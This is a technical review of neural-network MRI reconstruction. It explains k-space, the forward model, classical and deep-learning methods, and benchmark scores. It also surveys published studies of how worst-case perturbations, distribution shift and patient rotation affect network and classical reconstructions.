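# Robustness of AI-based MRI reconstruction to small perturbations and to new scanners

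## How an undersampled MRI scan becomes an image

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes cross-sectional images of the body from the radio signals that tissue emits inside a strong magnetic field. It shows soft tissue very well, but it is slow. A scan can easily exceed 30 minutes, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced a large public collection of raw scans. Long scans are expensive, and a patient who moves during one spoils the images. A scanner can save time by recording only part of the data, from which software then computes the image. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to do this computation, called reconstruction. On standard tests, the networks' images are closer to the full scan than those produced by older mathematical methods. A network's robustness is how well it stays accurate when the scan changes, for example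 because of a tiny disturbance in the measurements or a new scanner, body part or scan setting.

Hospitals can already buy this technology. In June 2025, the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared GE HealthCare's Sonic DL as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. This software option uses convolutional neural networks to reconstruct images from as little as a twelfth of the usual data. In the clearance summary, GE recommends lower default accelerations of 4 to 10 times, depending on the body part and field strength, and says that very high acceleration may make small, low-contrast lesions harder to detect. In December, the FDA (2025) cleared a group of Siemens scanners whose software includes Deep Resolve Boost. Siemens Healthineers' product page, *Deep Resolve Boost*, describes the feature as deep learning reconstruction from raw data to image.

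### k-space, coils and the forward model

An MRI scanner measures an image indirectly. Each measurement gives the strength of one spatial frequency, which is a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. The full set of measurements is called k-space. Its centre holds the low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and dark, and its outer parts hold the high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. When k-space is complete, an inverse Fourier transform converts it into an image in a single step.

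The scanner fills k-space line by line, so skipping lines saves time. The sampling mask specifies which lines to measure. The acceleration factor is the total number of lines divided by the number measured, so 4x acceleration means measuring about a quarter of k-space. Zbontar and colleagues always measure a block of neighbouring lines at the centre, which makes up 8% of all lines at 4x and 4% at 8x. They choose the remaining lines at random for knees and at even spacing for brains. In a scan of 320 lines, 4x acceleration leaves 80, with about 26 in the central block and 54 spread over the rest of k-space.

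Modern scanners listen with several receiver coils at once. Each coil picks up strong signals from the tissue near it and weak signals from tissue further away, and a sensitivity map records this response at every pixel. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, write the whole process as

y_i = M F S_i x + noise,  for i = 1, …, n_c

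The right-hand side describes the measurement from right to left. The true image x is a list of complex-valued pixels. S_i multiplies each pixel by the sensitivity of coil i at that pixel, F is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, and M is the sampling mask, which keeps only the chosen lines. The result y_i is the k-space data from coil i, and n_c is the number of coils, 15 for the knee scans in fastMRI. Stacking the data from all coils gives the shorter form y = A x + noise, where A, the forward model, contains the sensitivity maps, the Fourier transform and the mask.

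Software can only approximate A. It has to estimate the sensitivity maps, usually from the central block of k-space, and the estimate gets worse as that block shrinks. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, add that motion during the scan and unevenness in the magnetic field also leave the forward model only partly known.

### What the missing lines leave open

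The difficulty appears even in a row of four pixels imaged without noise by one coil that is equally sensitive everywhere. The row has four Fourier coefficients, numbered 0 to 3, and the scanner keeps only coefficients 0 and 2. Coefficient 0 is the sum of the pixels, and coefficient 2 is the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth.

These two numbers are 10 and 6 for both the image (5, 1, 3, 1) and the image (4, 1, 4, 1). The images differ by (1, 0, -1, 0), whose sum and alternating sum are both zero. This difference appears only in coefficients 1 and 3, which the scanner skipped, so adding any multiple of it to either image would not change the data.

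The null space of A is the set of all such invisible changes, meaning every z for which A z = 0. In this example it contains every change of the form (a, b, -a, -b). The data determine that the first and third pixels sum to 8 and that the second and fourth sum to 2, but not how each sum divides between its two pixels. If software fills the skipped coefficients with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform, it gets (4, 1, 4, 1), which splits each sum equally. In a real scan the same step, called zero-filling, lays displaced copies of the anatomy over one another, producing what are known as aliasing artefacts.

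Both images fit the measurements exactly, so more computing power does not help. Choosing between them requires more information, either from additional coils or from an assumption about what images of the body look like.

### How each family of methods fills the gap

Parallel imaging, which dates from the 1990s, uses the differences in sensitivity between coils to separate pixels that undersampling has mixed together. In the four-pixel example, one coil might respond fully to the first two pixels and at half strength to the last two, while a second coil does the reverse. For the true image (5, 1, 3, 1), the first coil's data give 6.5 for the first pixel plus half the third, and the second coil's data give 5.5 for half the first plus the third. Only 5 and 3 satisfy both equations, so the null space is gone. However, solving the equations amplifies noise. Noise in the two sums is multiplied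 by about 1.5 in the recovered pixels, and this factor would rise to about 7 if the weaker response were 0.9 instead of 0.5, because the two coils would then give almost the same information. Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical limit of parallel imaging at two- to threefold acceleration for this kind of reason. One version, SENSE, inverts the forward model directly, while another, GRAPPA, fills in the missing k-space lines from combinations of measured ones. Neither needs training on other patients, because the software computes the sensitivity maps or the combination weights from a calibration scan or from the centre of k-space.

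Classical sparsity-based methods, also known as compressed sensing, add an assumption: that the image has few non-zero coefficients in some fixed transform. They look for the image x that minimises

½ Σ_i ‖M F S_i x − y_i‖² + λ ‖H x‖₁

The first term measures the mismatch with the data. In the second, H is the transform, often a wavelet transform, and the l1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients. A common alternative, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The image (7, 1, 1, 1) also fits the four-pixel data, and its differences add up to 6, compared with 8 for the true image (5, 1, 3, 1), so total variation would favour the wrong image. Four pixels are far too few to test the method fairly, but the example shows that a sensible general rule can favour the wrong image among those that fit the data.

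Developers choose H by hand and tune the weight λ on example scans. When Zbontar and colleagues varied λ over several powers of ten, the values that gave the best pixel-error scores were generally larger than those that gave the best SSIM (a score of structural similarity, explained below). Larger values also produced smoother images that lacked the fine texture of the full scan. So even a classical method with no trained parts has a setting that suits one collection of scans better than another.

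A U-Net learns from examples instead of following a hand-made rule. It is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail from the first half to the second. In the fastMRI baseline, the software zero-fills each coil's data, combines the coil images into one, and feeds this image, artefacts included, to the network, which outputs a clean image in a single pass. The network has 3 million to 214 million weights, depending on the version, and training adjusts them to reduce the average absolute pixel error over 973 knee volumes. The software does not use the measured data again after the zero-filling step, and nothing in the design forces the output to agree with them.

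The variational network, or VarNet, goes back to the data repeatedly. Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, took the iterative procedure that solves the classical objective and turned a fixed number of its steps into the layers of a network. One step reads

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t A^H (A x_t − y) + CNN(x_t)

Here A x_t − y is the mismatch between the current image and the measurements. A^H, the conjugate transpose of A, converts that mismatch into an image, and η_t sets how far to correct it. CNN is a small convolutional network that cleans up the image. Training sets both η_t and the CNN's weights. The correction term cannot change the part of the image that lies in the null space. In the four-pixel example, it moves the first and third pixels up or down by the same amount, so the difference between them stays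 the same. A VarNet's output for that difference therefore comes from its convolutional networks, and so from its training scans.

Most later robustness studies use the version from Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues' *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2020). It has 12 such steps, each containing a U-Net, and about 30 million trained weights. It works on k-space between steps, and a small separate network estimates the sensitivity maps. Each step moves the estimate only part of the way towards the measured data and also adds the U-Net's output, so the final image may still deviate somewhat from the measured lines.

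An untrained network has no training set. The software starts from a convolutional network G with random weights θ and a fixed random input z, and adjusts θ until the image G_θ(z), passed through the forward model, reproduces the data of this one scan. The network's structure is the only assumption about images. Convolutional networks fit smooth, natural-looking structure before they fit noise, so developers stop the process early. They tune the stopping point and the architecture. *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020), the fullest early test, reports clearly better images than sparsity-based methods on fastMRI, results similar to those of a baseline trained network, and worse results than those of the best trained network. Fitting a new network to each scan also takes much longer than running a trained one.

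Diffusion models handle what images look like separately from how the scanner measured them. Developers add noise to fully sampled images and train a network to remove it. The network thus learns in which direction to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Reconstruction starts from pure noise and mixes denoising steps with corrections towards the measured data. Only the corrections depend on the mask, so one trained model can serve many masks, which Heckel and colleagues count among the main attractions of the approach. Runs that start from different noise can give different images, and the spread between them is a measure of uncertainty. Besides training the denoising network, developers tune the number of steps and the weight of the corrections.

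### The fully sampled reference and the scores

Judging a reconstruction requires a correct image for comparison, and for a patient the closest available is one from a complete scan. Researchers record all of k-space, compute a reference image from it, and then delete lines to imitate a faster scan, a procedure called retrospective undersampling. They give the method under test only the remaining lines and compare its output with the reference. In fastMRI, the reference is the root-sum-of-squares image, in which each pixel is the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes from all coils. This reference contains noise, so a reconstruction with less noise is penalized for the difference. Zbontar and colleagues point out that their simulated fast scans also do not account for how signal decay, eddy currents and field distortions can depend on the sampling pattern.

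The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) scores pixel error in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (max² / MSE)

where max is the brightest value in the reference and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. Suppose PSNR falls by 10 dB against the same reference. Then 10 log₁₀ (MSE_new / MSE_old) = 10, the logarithm is 1, and the squared error has grown tenfold. The typical error per pixel has grown by the square root of ten, a little over three times. A fall of 3 dB doubles the squared error.

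The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, 7 by 7 pixels in fastMRI. For windows a and b it is

SSIM = (2 μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2 σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

with μ for the mean brightness of a window, σ² for its variance, σ_ab for the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ for small constants that keep the fraction stable. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. Averaging over all window positions gives the score of the image, and identical images score 1.

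Most experiments in this field use the fastMRI dataset. It contains fully sampled raw k-space data from 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans, plus finished images from 20,000 other examinations. *MosaicMRI* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of raw musculoskeletal scans, cites later fastMRI releases that added breast and prostate scans. Although numerous, the original raw scans come from a narrow range of sources. Every knee scan came from one of four Siemens scanner models under a single hospital's protocol, and the brain scans came from 11 Siemens magnets at five clinical locations.

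On the held-out knee scans, with several coils, the scores of three methods were as follows.

| Method | PSNR, 4x | SSIM, 4x | PSNR, 8x | SSIM, 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (Zbontar and colleagues) | 30.88 | 0.628 | 28.25 | 0.593 |
| U-Net (Zbontar and colleagues) | 35.91 | 0.904 | 33.57 | 0.858 |
| VarNet (Sriram and colleagues) | 40 | 0.930 | 37 | 0.890 |

The 5 dB gap between total variation and the U-Net at 4x corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in squared error. Part of VarNet's lead in SSIM may come from its training, since Sriram and colleagues trained it to maximise SSIM, whereas the U-Net was trained to minimise absolute pixel error. The test scans come from the same scanners and protocol as the training scans, which is the most favourable setting for a trained network.

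### Three separate questions about robustness

Darestani and colleagues distinguish three things that "robust" can mean, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

A worst-case perturbation is a small change e to the measurements y of a single scan, chosen to do the most damage to the output of one particular reconstruction method. The experimenter holds its relative size ε = ‖e‖ / ‖y‖ to a small value and searches for e by optimisation. Even a small change can distort the image badly. The search helps show how bad the error could become, which is useful even though nobody expects an attacker inside a closed system like a scanner, since coil faults, magnet drift and patient motion also disturb the measurements, though not in the most harmful direction.

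Distribution shift concerns whole collections of scans, and nobody chooses the change to cause harm. It occurs, for example, when a hospital uses a network on scans from another manufacturer's machine, or on ankle scans when the network was trained on knees. The measure of interest is the average score over many ordinary patients, which often falls.

A reconstruction can lose small details even when the scan resembles the training data and has not been perturbed, and the usual scores barely change when this happens. For example, a 320 by 320 pixel slice reconstructed at a PSNR of 36 dB might be missing a 10-pixel lesion whose brightness differed from its surroundings by a fifth of the maximum. The loss would add about 1.6% to the squared error and lower PSNR by 0.07 dB. For that reason, Zbontar and colleagues call for studies in which radiologists read both the full scan and the accelerated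 one and check that the diagnosis is the same.

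## How small worst-case perturbations distort a reconstruction

To find a worst-case perturbation e for a scan with k-space data y and a reconstruction method f, researchers fix the size limit ε and try to solve

maximise ‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖² subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε ‖y‖

The first expression measures how much the reconstructed image changes. For a neural network, nobody can find the worst-case e exactly, because the image change has many local maxima as e varies. Researchers instead search for one of these maxima, usually with projected gradient ascent.

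### The search, step by step

The software starts from a small random e and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small adjustment to e increases the image change fastest. It cannot start from e = 0, because the image change is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. The software computes the gradient by backpropagation, as developers do when training a network, but it keeps the weights fixed and varies the data.

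The software then takes a step by adding a multiple of the gradient to e. If this makes e longer than the permitted length ε‖y‖, the software projects it back to that length by multiplying it by ε‖y‖ / ‖e‖, which keeps its direction. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the image change stops growing.

The two-coil example of parallel imaging illustrates this search. With the weaker response at 0.9, pixels of 5 and 3 give readings of 7.7 and 7.5. If both readings rise by 0.1, solving the two equations gives 5.05 and 3.05. If the first rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, a change of the same length, the solution is 6 and 2, an error 19 times as large. Gradient ascent finds this second direction almost at once. If it starts with an error in the first reading alone, which the equations amplify about 7 times, one step of size 1 and a projection turn that error into a nearly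 equal rise and fall, which the equations amplify 10 times, the maximum.

Published attacks vary the recipe. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, ran ten rounds and applied the size limit to each coil separately. To reduce the risk of ending on a low peak, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the search from several random starts and kept the worst result. The attack that drew wide attention to the problem uses a penalty instead of a projection. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, look for a change r to the image x that maximises

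½ ‖f(y + A r) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2) ‖r‖²

Here the weight λ controls the size of r only indirectly, and the algorithm has no stopping rule. Antun and colleagues chose the number of rounds by experiment, using 2,000 to 6,000 for one network and as few as 12 to 24 for another. Darestani and colleagues found it difficult to tune λ to produce a perturbation of a given size, so they used projection.

Any search for the worst-case perturbation gives only a lower limit on the possible damage, because it may miss a more damaging one. A search that finds little damage therefore does not prove that a reconstruction method is stable.

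### Changing the image or changing k-space

Antun and colleagues add the perturbation r to the image x so that a person can compare x with x + r and judge whether the difference matters. Any part of r in the null space would only increase the penalty, so the search tends to remove it.

With a single coil, it hardly matters whether the search changes the image or the k-space data, because every change to the measured lines corresponds to an image change of the same length. With 15 coils at 4x acceleration, however, the scanner records almost four numbers per pixel, and most changes to these data do not correspond to any image because they would make the coils' readings inconsistent with one another. A fault in one coil produces this kind of change, and only a search in k-space includes such changes.

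Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, add two practical objections to perturbing the full image. An accelerated scan does not provide a full image, and the forward model used to translate the perturbation into k-space is an estimate. They perturb the zero-filled image instead.

### How large a 2% perturbation is

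Energy is proportional to squared length, so a perturbation with ε = 0.02 has 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of the energy of the data. This puts it 34 dB below the signal (20 log₁₀ 0.02 = −34). A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves total energy, so if the perturbation spread evenly over a zero-filled image, each pixel would change by about 2% of the image's typical brightness, which is hard to notice. Morshuis and colleagues used values of ε up to 0.025, and Darestani and colleagues used values up to 0.08, at which the perturbation has 0.64% of the energy of the data and is 22 dB below the signal.

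These totals don't show how unevenly the signal is distributed across k-space. If the outer lines of a scan hold 1% of the energy, the signal there has a tenth of the length of the whole. A perturbation with ε = 0.02 concentrated on those lines is then a fifth as large as the signal there. Since the outer lines carry edges and fine texture, a change that is tiny overall may be substantial for small details.

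### Why random noise of the same size does much less

Every scan contains random noise, often as large as these perturbations, but the networks still produce good images because very little of the noise lies along the most harmful direction. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 in N dimensions add up to 1. Since no component is special, each square averages 1/N, so a typical component is about 1/√N. The data for one slice contain on the order of 100,000 numbers, and 1/√100,000 is about 0.003. Random noise therefore typically has only about 0.3% of its length along any one direction. For a tenth of its length to lie along the most harmful direction, that component would have to be more than 30 standard deviations from its average.

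The damage from random noise also depends on how many harmful directions there are. If a method amplifies errors 100 times in one direction and leaves their size unchanged in the other 99,999, it amplifies random noise by the root mean square over all directions, √((100² + 99,999)/100,000), or about 1.05. A test with random noise would show almost nothing wrong, while a worst-case search would find the factor of 100. If 1,000 directions had that factor, random noise would grow about tenfold, and ordinary testing would reveal the problem.

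The same gap appears in classification, where software assigns an image to a category. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change that alters its output. In MRI, Genzel and colleagues compared worst-case perturbations with Gaussian noise on fastMRI knee images of 320 by 320 pixels. The largest worst-case perturbations produced tiny vessel-like structures in the reconstructed fat around the joint, while Gaussian noise of the same size did not impair the networks.

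### Six networks and three tests

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun and colleagues tested six networks. Four of them reconstruct MRI scans. AUTOMAP learns the entire mapping from k-space to image, including the Fourier transform. DAGAN cleans up a zero-filled image with a U-Net trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Deep MRI alternates five small convolutional networks with steps that put the measured data back. MRI-VN is the variational network of Hammernik and colleagues. The other two, Ell 50 and Med 50, reconstruct computed tomography (CT) images from 50 X-ray views instead of 1,000. They share an architecture, but Ell 50 was trained on drawings of ellipses and Med 50 on patient scans.

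In the first test, Antun and colleagues searched for tiny worst-case perturbations. In the second, they added card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to an image, simulated the scan, and checked whether the additions were still visible after reconstruction. These additions are small in area but clearly visible, and they stand in for details such as a small tumour. In the third, they gave each network more measurements than in training and recorded the PSNR. Scanner users may well do the same, since Antun and colleagues note that Philips machines with compressed sensing let the user change the sampling rate for every scan.

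| Network | Training images and share of data sampled | Tiny perturbations | Symbols and letters | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, one coil, 60% | Failed | Passed | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, one coil, 20% | No result shown | Failed: strong blurring | Quality fell |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, one coil, 33% | Failed | Passed | Quality rose |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Failed | Partly failed | Quality levelled off |
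| Med 50 | Patient CT, 50 views | Failed, less severely | No result shown | Quality fell |
| Ell 50 | Drawn ellipses, 50 views | No result shown | Failed: nothing visible | Quality fell most |

Deep MRI failed the test with worst-case perturbations but passed the test of reproducing unfamiliar details, even though Antun and colleagues made the second test harder by lowering the sampling rate from 33% to 25%. Its training set, heart scans of five people, contained no letters or card symbols like those in the test. Similarly, AUTOMAP reproduced a heart symbol in a brain image until a worst-case perturbation wiped it out. So a network can reproduce details absent from its training data and still be very sensitive to a tiny change in its input. Antun and colleagues observed that the networks most stable in one of these tests tended to be the most unstable in the other.

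Deep MRI's last step replaces the image's values at the measured frequencies with the measurements themselves, so the output at those frequencies can change only by the tiny perturbation. Any other change in the image must come from the skipped frequencies, which the network fills in. Checking that the image agrees with the data would therefore not reveal the artefact.

In the third test, most networks can accept extra data because a fixed first step, such as zero-filling, turns any number of samples into an image of the same size. AUTOMAP has no such step, so its input size is fixed. DAGAN and the two CT networks got worse with more data, probably because they had learned to remove the artefacts of one sampling rate, and other rates produce different artefacts. Deep MRI improved, as a classical method would. Its developers had trained it at one rate but with many different random masks,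 and it reinserts whatever data the scanner measures. Antun and colleagues concluded that each sampling pattern needs its own network, perhaps hundreds in all, but Deep MRI's result counts against such a general rule.

### Artefacts that resemble anatomy or ordinary noise

A failed reconstruction does little harm if the failure is obvious. For Deep MRI, Antun and colleagues saved the perturbation after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 rounds of optimisation. The 6,000-round perturbation distorted the heart so badly that a clinician would reject the image. The 2,000-round perturbation was invisible in the full image but produced a false structure that is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

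With AUTOMAP, by contrast, both the worst-case perturbations and the damage to the image looked like white noise, while the heart symbol gradually disappeared. Noise is common in MRI, so a noisy image would not by itself make a radiologist suspect that the software had erased something. Antun and colleagues found no common type of artefact across the six networks that a radiologist could learn to recognise.

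The more clinically convincing example comes from Morshuis and colleagues, who examined knee images with a senior radiologist. The full scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. At 8x acceleration with 2% worst-case noise, the U-Net's image showed a thickened ligament that a reader could take for an acute injury, and VarNet's image suggested an old tear. The same noise was barely visible when they added it to the fully sampled data.

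### Limits of the 2020 tests, and attacks on newer networks

Three of the four MRI networks used a single coil, which Zhang and colleagues say has little practical application. The fourth, MRI-VN, used several. Antun and colleagues trained it themselves at a sampling rate of 15%, whereas its developers had used 25% and 33%, so part of its trouble with small details may come from the harder task. The networks were published in 2017 and 2018, and better ones have since replaced them.

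Genzel and colleagues also object that the first test's results are mostly pictures, which don't show how the error grows with the size of the perturbation. They suspect that the developers trained the networks on noiseless data, which can make a network unstable. Noiseless training cannot be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP failed as well, and Antun and colleagues list it as trained with added noise.

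Antun and colleagues also ran sparsity-based reconstructions on the same perturbed data, and these hardly changed, so the data still contained enough information for a good image. The comparison was one-sided, however, because the search had tailored every perturbation to a network, so it does not show that classical methods are stable. Attacks designed for classical methods damage their reconstructions too.

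Attacks on multi-coil data and newer networks have confirmed the central finding. Darestani and colleagues attacked reconstructions of ten knee images and found both the U-Net and VarNet sensitive. Morshuis and colleagues obtained similar results with smaller versions of the two networks. VarNet scored higher throughout, but its SSIM fell about as fast as the U-Net's, so its repeated comparison with the measured data gave no visible protection. This may be because the data-consistency steps themselves amplify the disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a related network and passed the disturbed data through single parts of it, one data-consistency step visibly degraded the image, while one clean-up network changed it very little.

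The damage also depends on which part of the image the search targets. Genzel and colleagues reported that the medically important centre of the knee remained largely unaffected, but their search maximised the error over the whole image and gave no extra weight to the small region that matters for a diagnosis. When Morshuis and colleagues restricted the search to boxes marking known abnormalities, the same amount of noise did much more damage inside those boxes.

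Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) describe the most recent attack in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. They searched for perturbations that would make the standard fastMRI U-Net and VarNet add a false detail, a short white line, to their reconstructions. On multi-coil brain scans, the zero-filled images with and without the perturbation agreed to about 60 dB. The U-Net's two reconstructions agreed to only 26 dB on average, so the typical pixel difference, relative to peak brightness, was about 60 times larger than in the zero-filled images. VarNet's agreed to 42 dB, which makes the difference roughly 8 times larger.

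These numbers do not translate directly into values of ε, because Buğday and colleagues limited the change in each k-space value to one millionth in their units, instead of limiting the total length of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues had earlier avoided this kind of limit in k-space because the signal is much stronger at the centre than at the edges, so the same cap allows a far larger relative change in the outer lines.

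### What the test means without an attacker

An attacker would need access to the raw data inside the scanner's software and, for the searches described here, to the network's weights. Anyone with that access would probably find it easier to alter the finished image directly. The main reason to run worst-case tests is therefore safety rather than protection against attackers.

If a hospital knew the largest error that any disturbance up to ε = 0.02 could cause, it would not need to predict which disturbances will occur. Gradient searches cannot guarantee such a limit, because they only show that the worst error is at least as large as the one they found. They can disprove a proposed limit by finding a disturbance that causes a larger error.

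Another argument is that worst-case perturbations resemble changes that occur in real scans. Antun and colleagues suggest that a change to the image could represent slight movement or differences in anatomy, and a change to k-space could represent faulty equipment or noise. Morshuis and colleagues found that the noise in the background of their images was similar in scale to their worst-case noise, and took this as a sign that similar noise could occur in practice. Buğday and colleagues go further and conclude that noise alone can easily produce false details. But similar size is weak evidence when random noise has only 0.3% of its length in the harmful direction, and Buğday and colleagues report no test with random noise.

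In one check, Antun and colleagues took the smallest Deep MRI perturbation and added random noise with a quarter of its magnitude. The artefact remained, and they infer that damaging noise is not necessarily rare. However, in so many dimensions, adding random noise barely changes the harmful component, so the artefact should remain whether or not random noise alone is likely to produce it. They acknowledge that estimating the probability of damaging noise may be very difficult.

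Faults and movement have more structure than noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines a case between random noise and the worst case, which is the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace. A random subspace of 1,000 dimensions out of 100,000 typically contains √(1,000/100,000), or 10%, of the length of any given direction, compared with 0.3% for a single random direction. A real fault need not be the worst change in its subspace, and that subspace is not random, so the fault may align with the harmful direction more closely than this or not at all.

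Morshuis and colleagues simulated a patient lying at a slightly different angle. They tried every rotation up to 5 degrees either way in steps of 0.1 degrees, and turned each reconstruction back before comparing it with the full scan. Rotation did less damage than worst-case noise, as one would expect when only the angle can vary. Still, in one case at 8x acceleration, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made the cruciate ligament look fuzzy in the U-Net's image, so that a reader might diagnose a tear instead of a mild sprain. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the fully sampled image. SSIM dropped substantially over a range of angles, and a patient could lie at any of them by chance.

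## Whether classical methods hold up better when they are attacked too

Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning is typically unstable in image reconstruction and that sparsity-based methods are not, but they had attacked only the networks. Later researchers, including Darestani and colleagues, replied that a fair comparison requires searching for harmful perturbations separately for each method.

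### Computing a gradient for a classical method

Searching for a perturbation requires the gradient of the reconstructed image with respect to the data. Standard software can compute this gradient for a network, but a sparsity-based image is the solution to a minimisation problem, and no formula gives that solution directly. Researchers could estimate the gradient by changing one k-space value at a time and repeating the reconstruction. With 100,000 values, however, each round of the search would require 100,000 reconstructions, which would take more than a day at one second each.

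Genzel and colleagues instead unrolled the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), the algorithm that computes the total variation image. Each round of ADMM has three steps. The first solves a linear system for an image that fits both the data and a working copy of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The second shrinks every difference in the copy by a fixed amount, setting any smaller than that amount to zero. The third updates a correction term that brings the copy and the image's actual differences into agreement. Software can differentiate all three steps, so a fixed number of rounds, written one after another, is in effect a network without trained weights. Gradient ascent can therefore find perturbations for total variation as it does for a U-Net.

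The shrinking step can make this search miss weaknesses. If the fixed amount is 0.2, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.3, but differences of 0.15 and 0.16 both become 0. The gradient for the smaller differences is therefore zero, even though raising one of them to 0.4 would put an edge into the image.

Genzel and colleagues plotted the average relative error of the reconstructions against the relative size of the perturbation. Their test images included synthetic ellipses and fastMRI knees. Besides U-Nets, they tested two versions of a densely connected convolutional network called Tiramisu, one that starts from the zero-filled image and a "fully learned" one that maps k-space straight to the image. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2022) reused their code and both Tiramisu networks. It describes Genzel and colleagues' result as similar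 robustness for networks and total variation, provided that the networks are exposed to random measurement noise during training. Darestani and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Genzel and colleagues' paper: "superior robustness of the learned reconstruction schemes".

Adding noise during training makes a network worse at recovering features unlike those in its training data. The comparable setting in total variation is the weight λ. Alaifari and colleagues tuned λ separately for each perturbation size in their experiments, which gave total variation an advantage it would not have on a scanner, where the size of a disturbance isn't known in advance.

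The two kinds of method also failed differently. Total variation images deteriorated everywhere, with smooth changes in brightness breaking up into flat steps, while the networks produced new features that looked meaningful. Alaifari and colleagues call the networks' artefacts arguably worse, but add that the artefacts became severe only at relatively high noise levels and that the new features were already visible in the perturbation.

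### Four methods and sixteen pairings

Darestani and colleagues compared four reconstruction methods on ten fastMRI knee images with proton-density weighting, a common scan setting, using multi-coil data at 4x acceleration. The methods were a U-Net, VarNet, l1 minimisation with a wavelet transform, and an untrained network called ConvDecoder. For each image, they computed one perturbation per method, with relative sizes up to ε = 0.08, and applied every perturbation to all four methods.

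They attacked the U-Net and VarNet by projected gradient ascent. For l1 minimisation they avoided unrolling by adjusting an image x and the perturbation e together to minimise

½ ‖A x − (A x* + e)‖² + λ ‖H x‖₁ − β ‖x − x*‖²

where x* is the true image. The first two terms are the usual classical objective, applied to perturbed data. The third rewards distance from the true image, so x moves away from x*, while e changes to make the data agree with the displaced image. A projection keeps e within the permitted length. The software then discards x and runs an ordinary l1 reconstruction on the perturbed data to find the actual damage. For ConvDecoder, Darestani and colleagues applied the same procedure to the network's own fitting objective.

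All four methods lost accuracy under perturbations made for them. Perturbations made for the U-Net had a relatively mild effect on l1 minimisation, as Antun and colleagues had seen. But those made for l1 minimisation damaged its images significantly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net's. Attacks on l1 minimisation at ε = 0.08 had a similar effect when Darestani and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier or discrete cosine transform, so the choice of wavelets did not cause the damage.

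On average, ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and l1 minimisation, and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, and there is further reason for caution because they searched for perturbations in two different ways. For the U-Net and VarNet, the search directly increases the change in the final image. For ConvDecoder and l1 minimisation, it optimises a substitute objective, and the change in the image is measured only after the search ends. ConvDecoder could therefore have appeared slightly more robust because the attack on it was weaker.

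The curves also show how much accuracy each method lost, not how good the perturbed images were. In the published fastMRI scores for knees at 4x, VarNet starts about 9 dB ahead of total variation, so it could lose several decibels more than a classical method and still produce an image closer to the reference.

### Parallel imaging at 2x and 4x

Parallel imaging can also fail under attack, even though it makes no assumption about what images look like. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested it in *Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations*, using fastMRI knee data from 15 coils and brain data from 16. They attacked CG-SENSE, which solves the SENSE equations iteratively with the conjugate gradient algorithm. They unrolled ten iterations, computed the gradient once, and shifted the values in the zero-filled image up or down according to the gradient's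 sign. Each shift was 1/255 of the largest value, about one grey level in an ordinary digital image.

At 4x acceleration, the perturbation did not visibly change the zero-filled or the fully sampled image, but the CG-SENSE reconstruction had obvious artefacts. GRAPPA and wavelet-based compressed sensing also failed, even though Zhang and colleagues had computed the perturbations for CG-SENSE alone. At 2x, they tested CG-SENSE and GRAPPA, and both reconstructions changed only slightly.

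In the two-coil example of parallel imaging, if one coil's reading rises and the other's falls by the same amount, solving the equations enlarges that change tenfold when each coil's weaker response is 0.9, but only twofold when it is 0.5. Higher acceleration has a similar effect because the same coils have to separate more overlapping pixels. Parallel imaging is usually limited to two- to threefold acceleration in the clinic, so the failures at 4x lie outside its normal range, though well within the range in which developers use networks.

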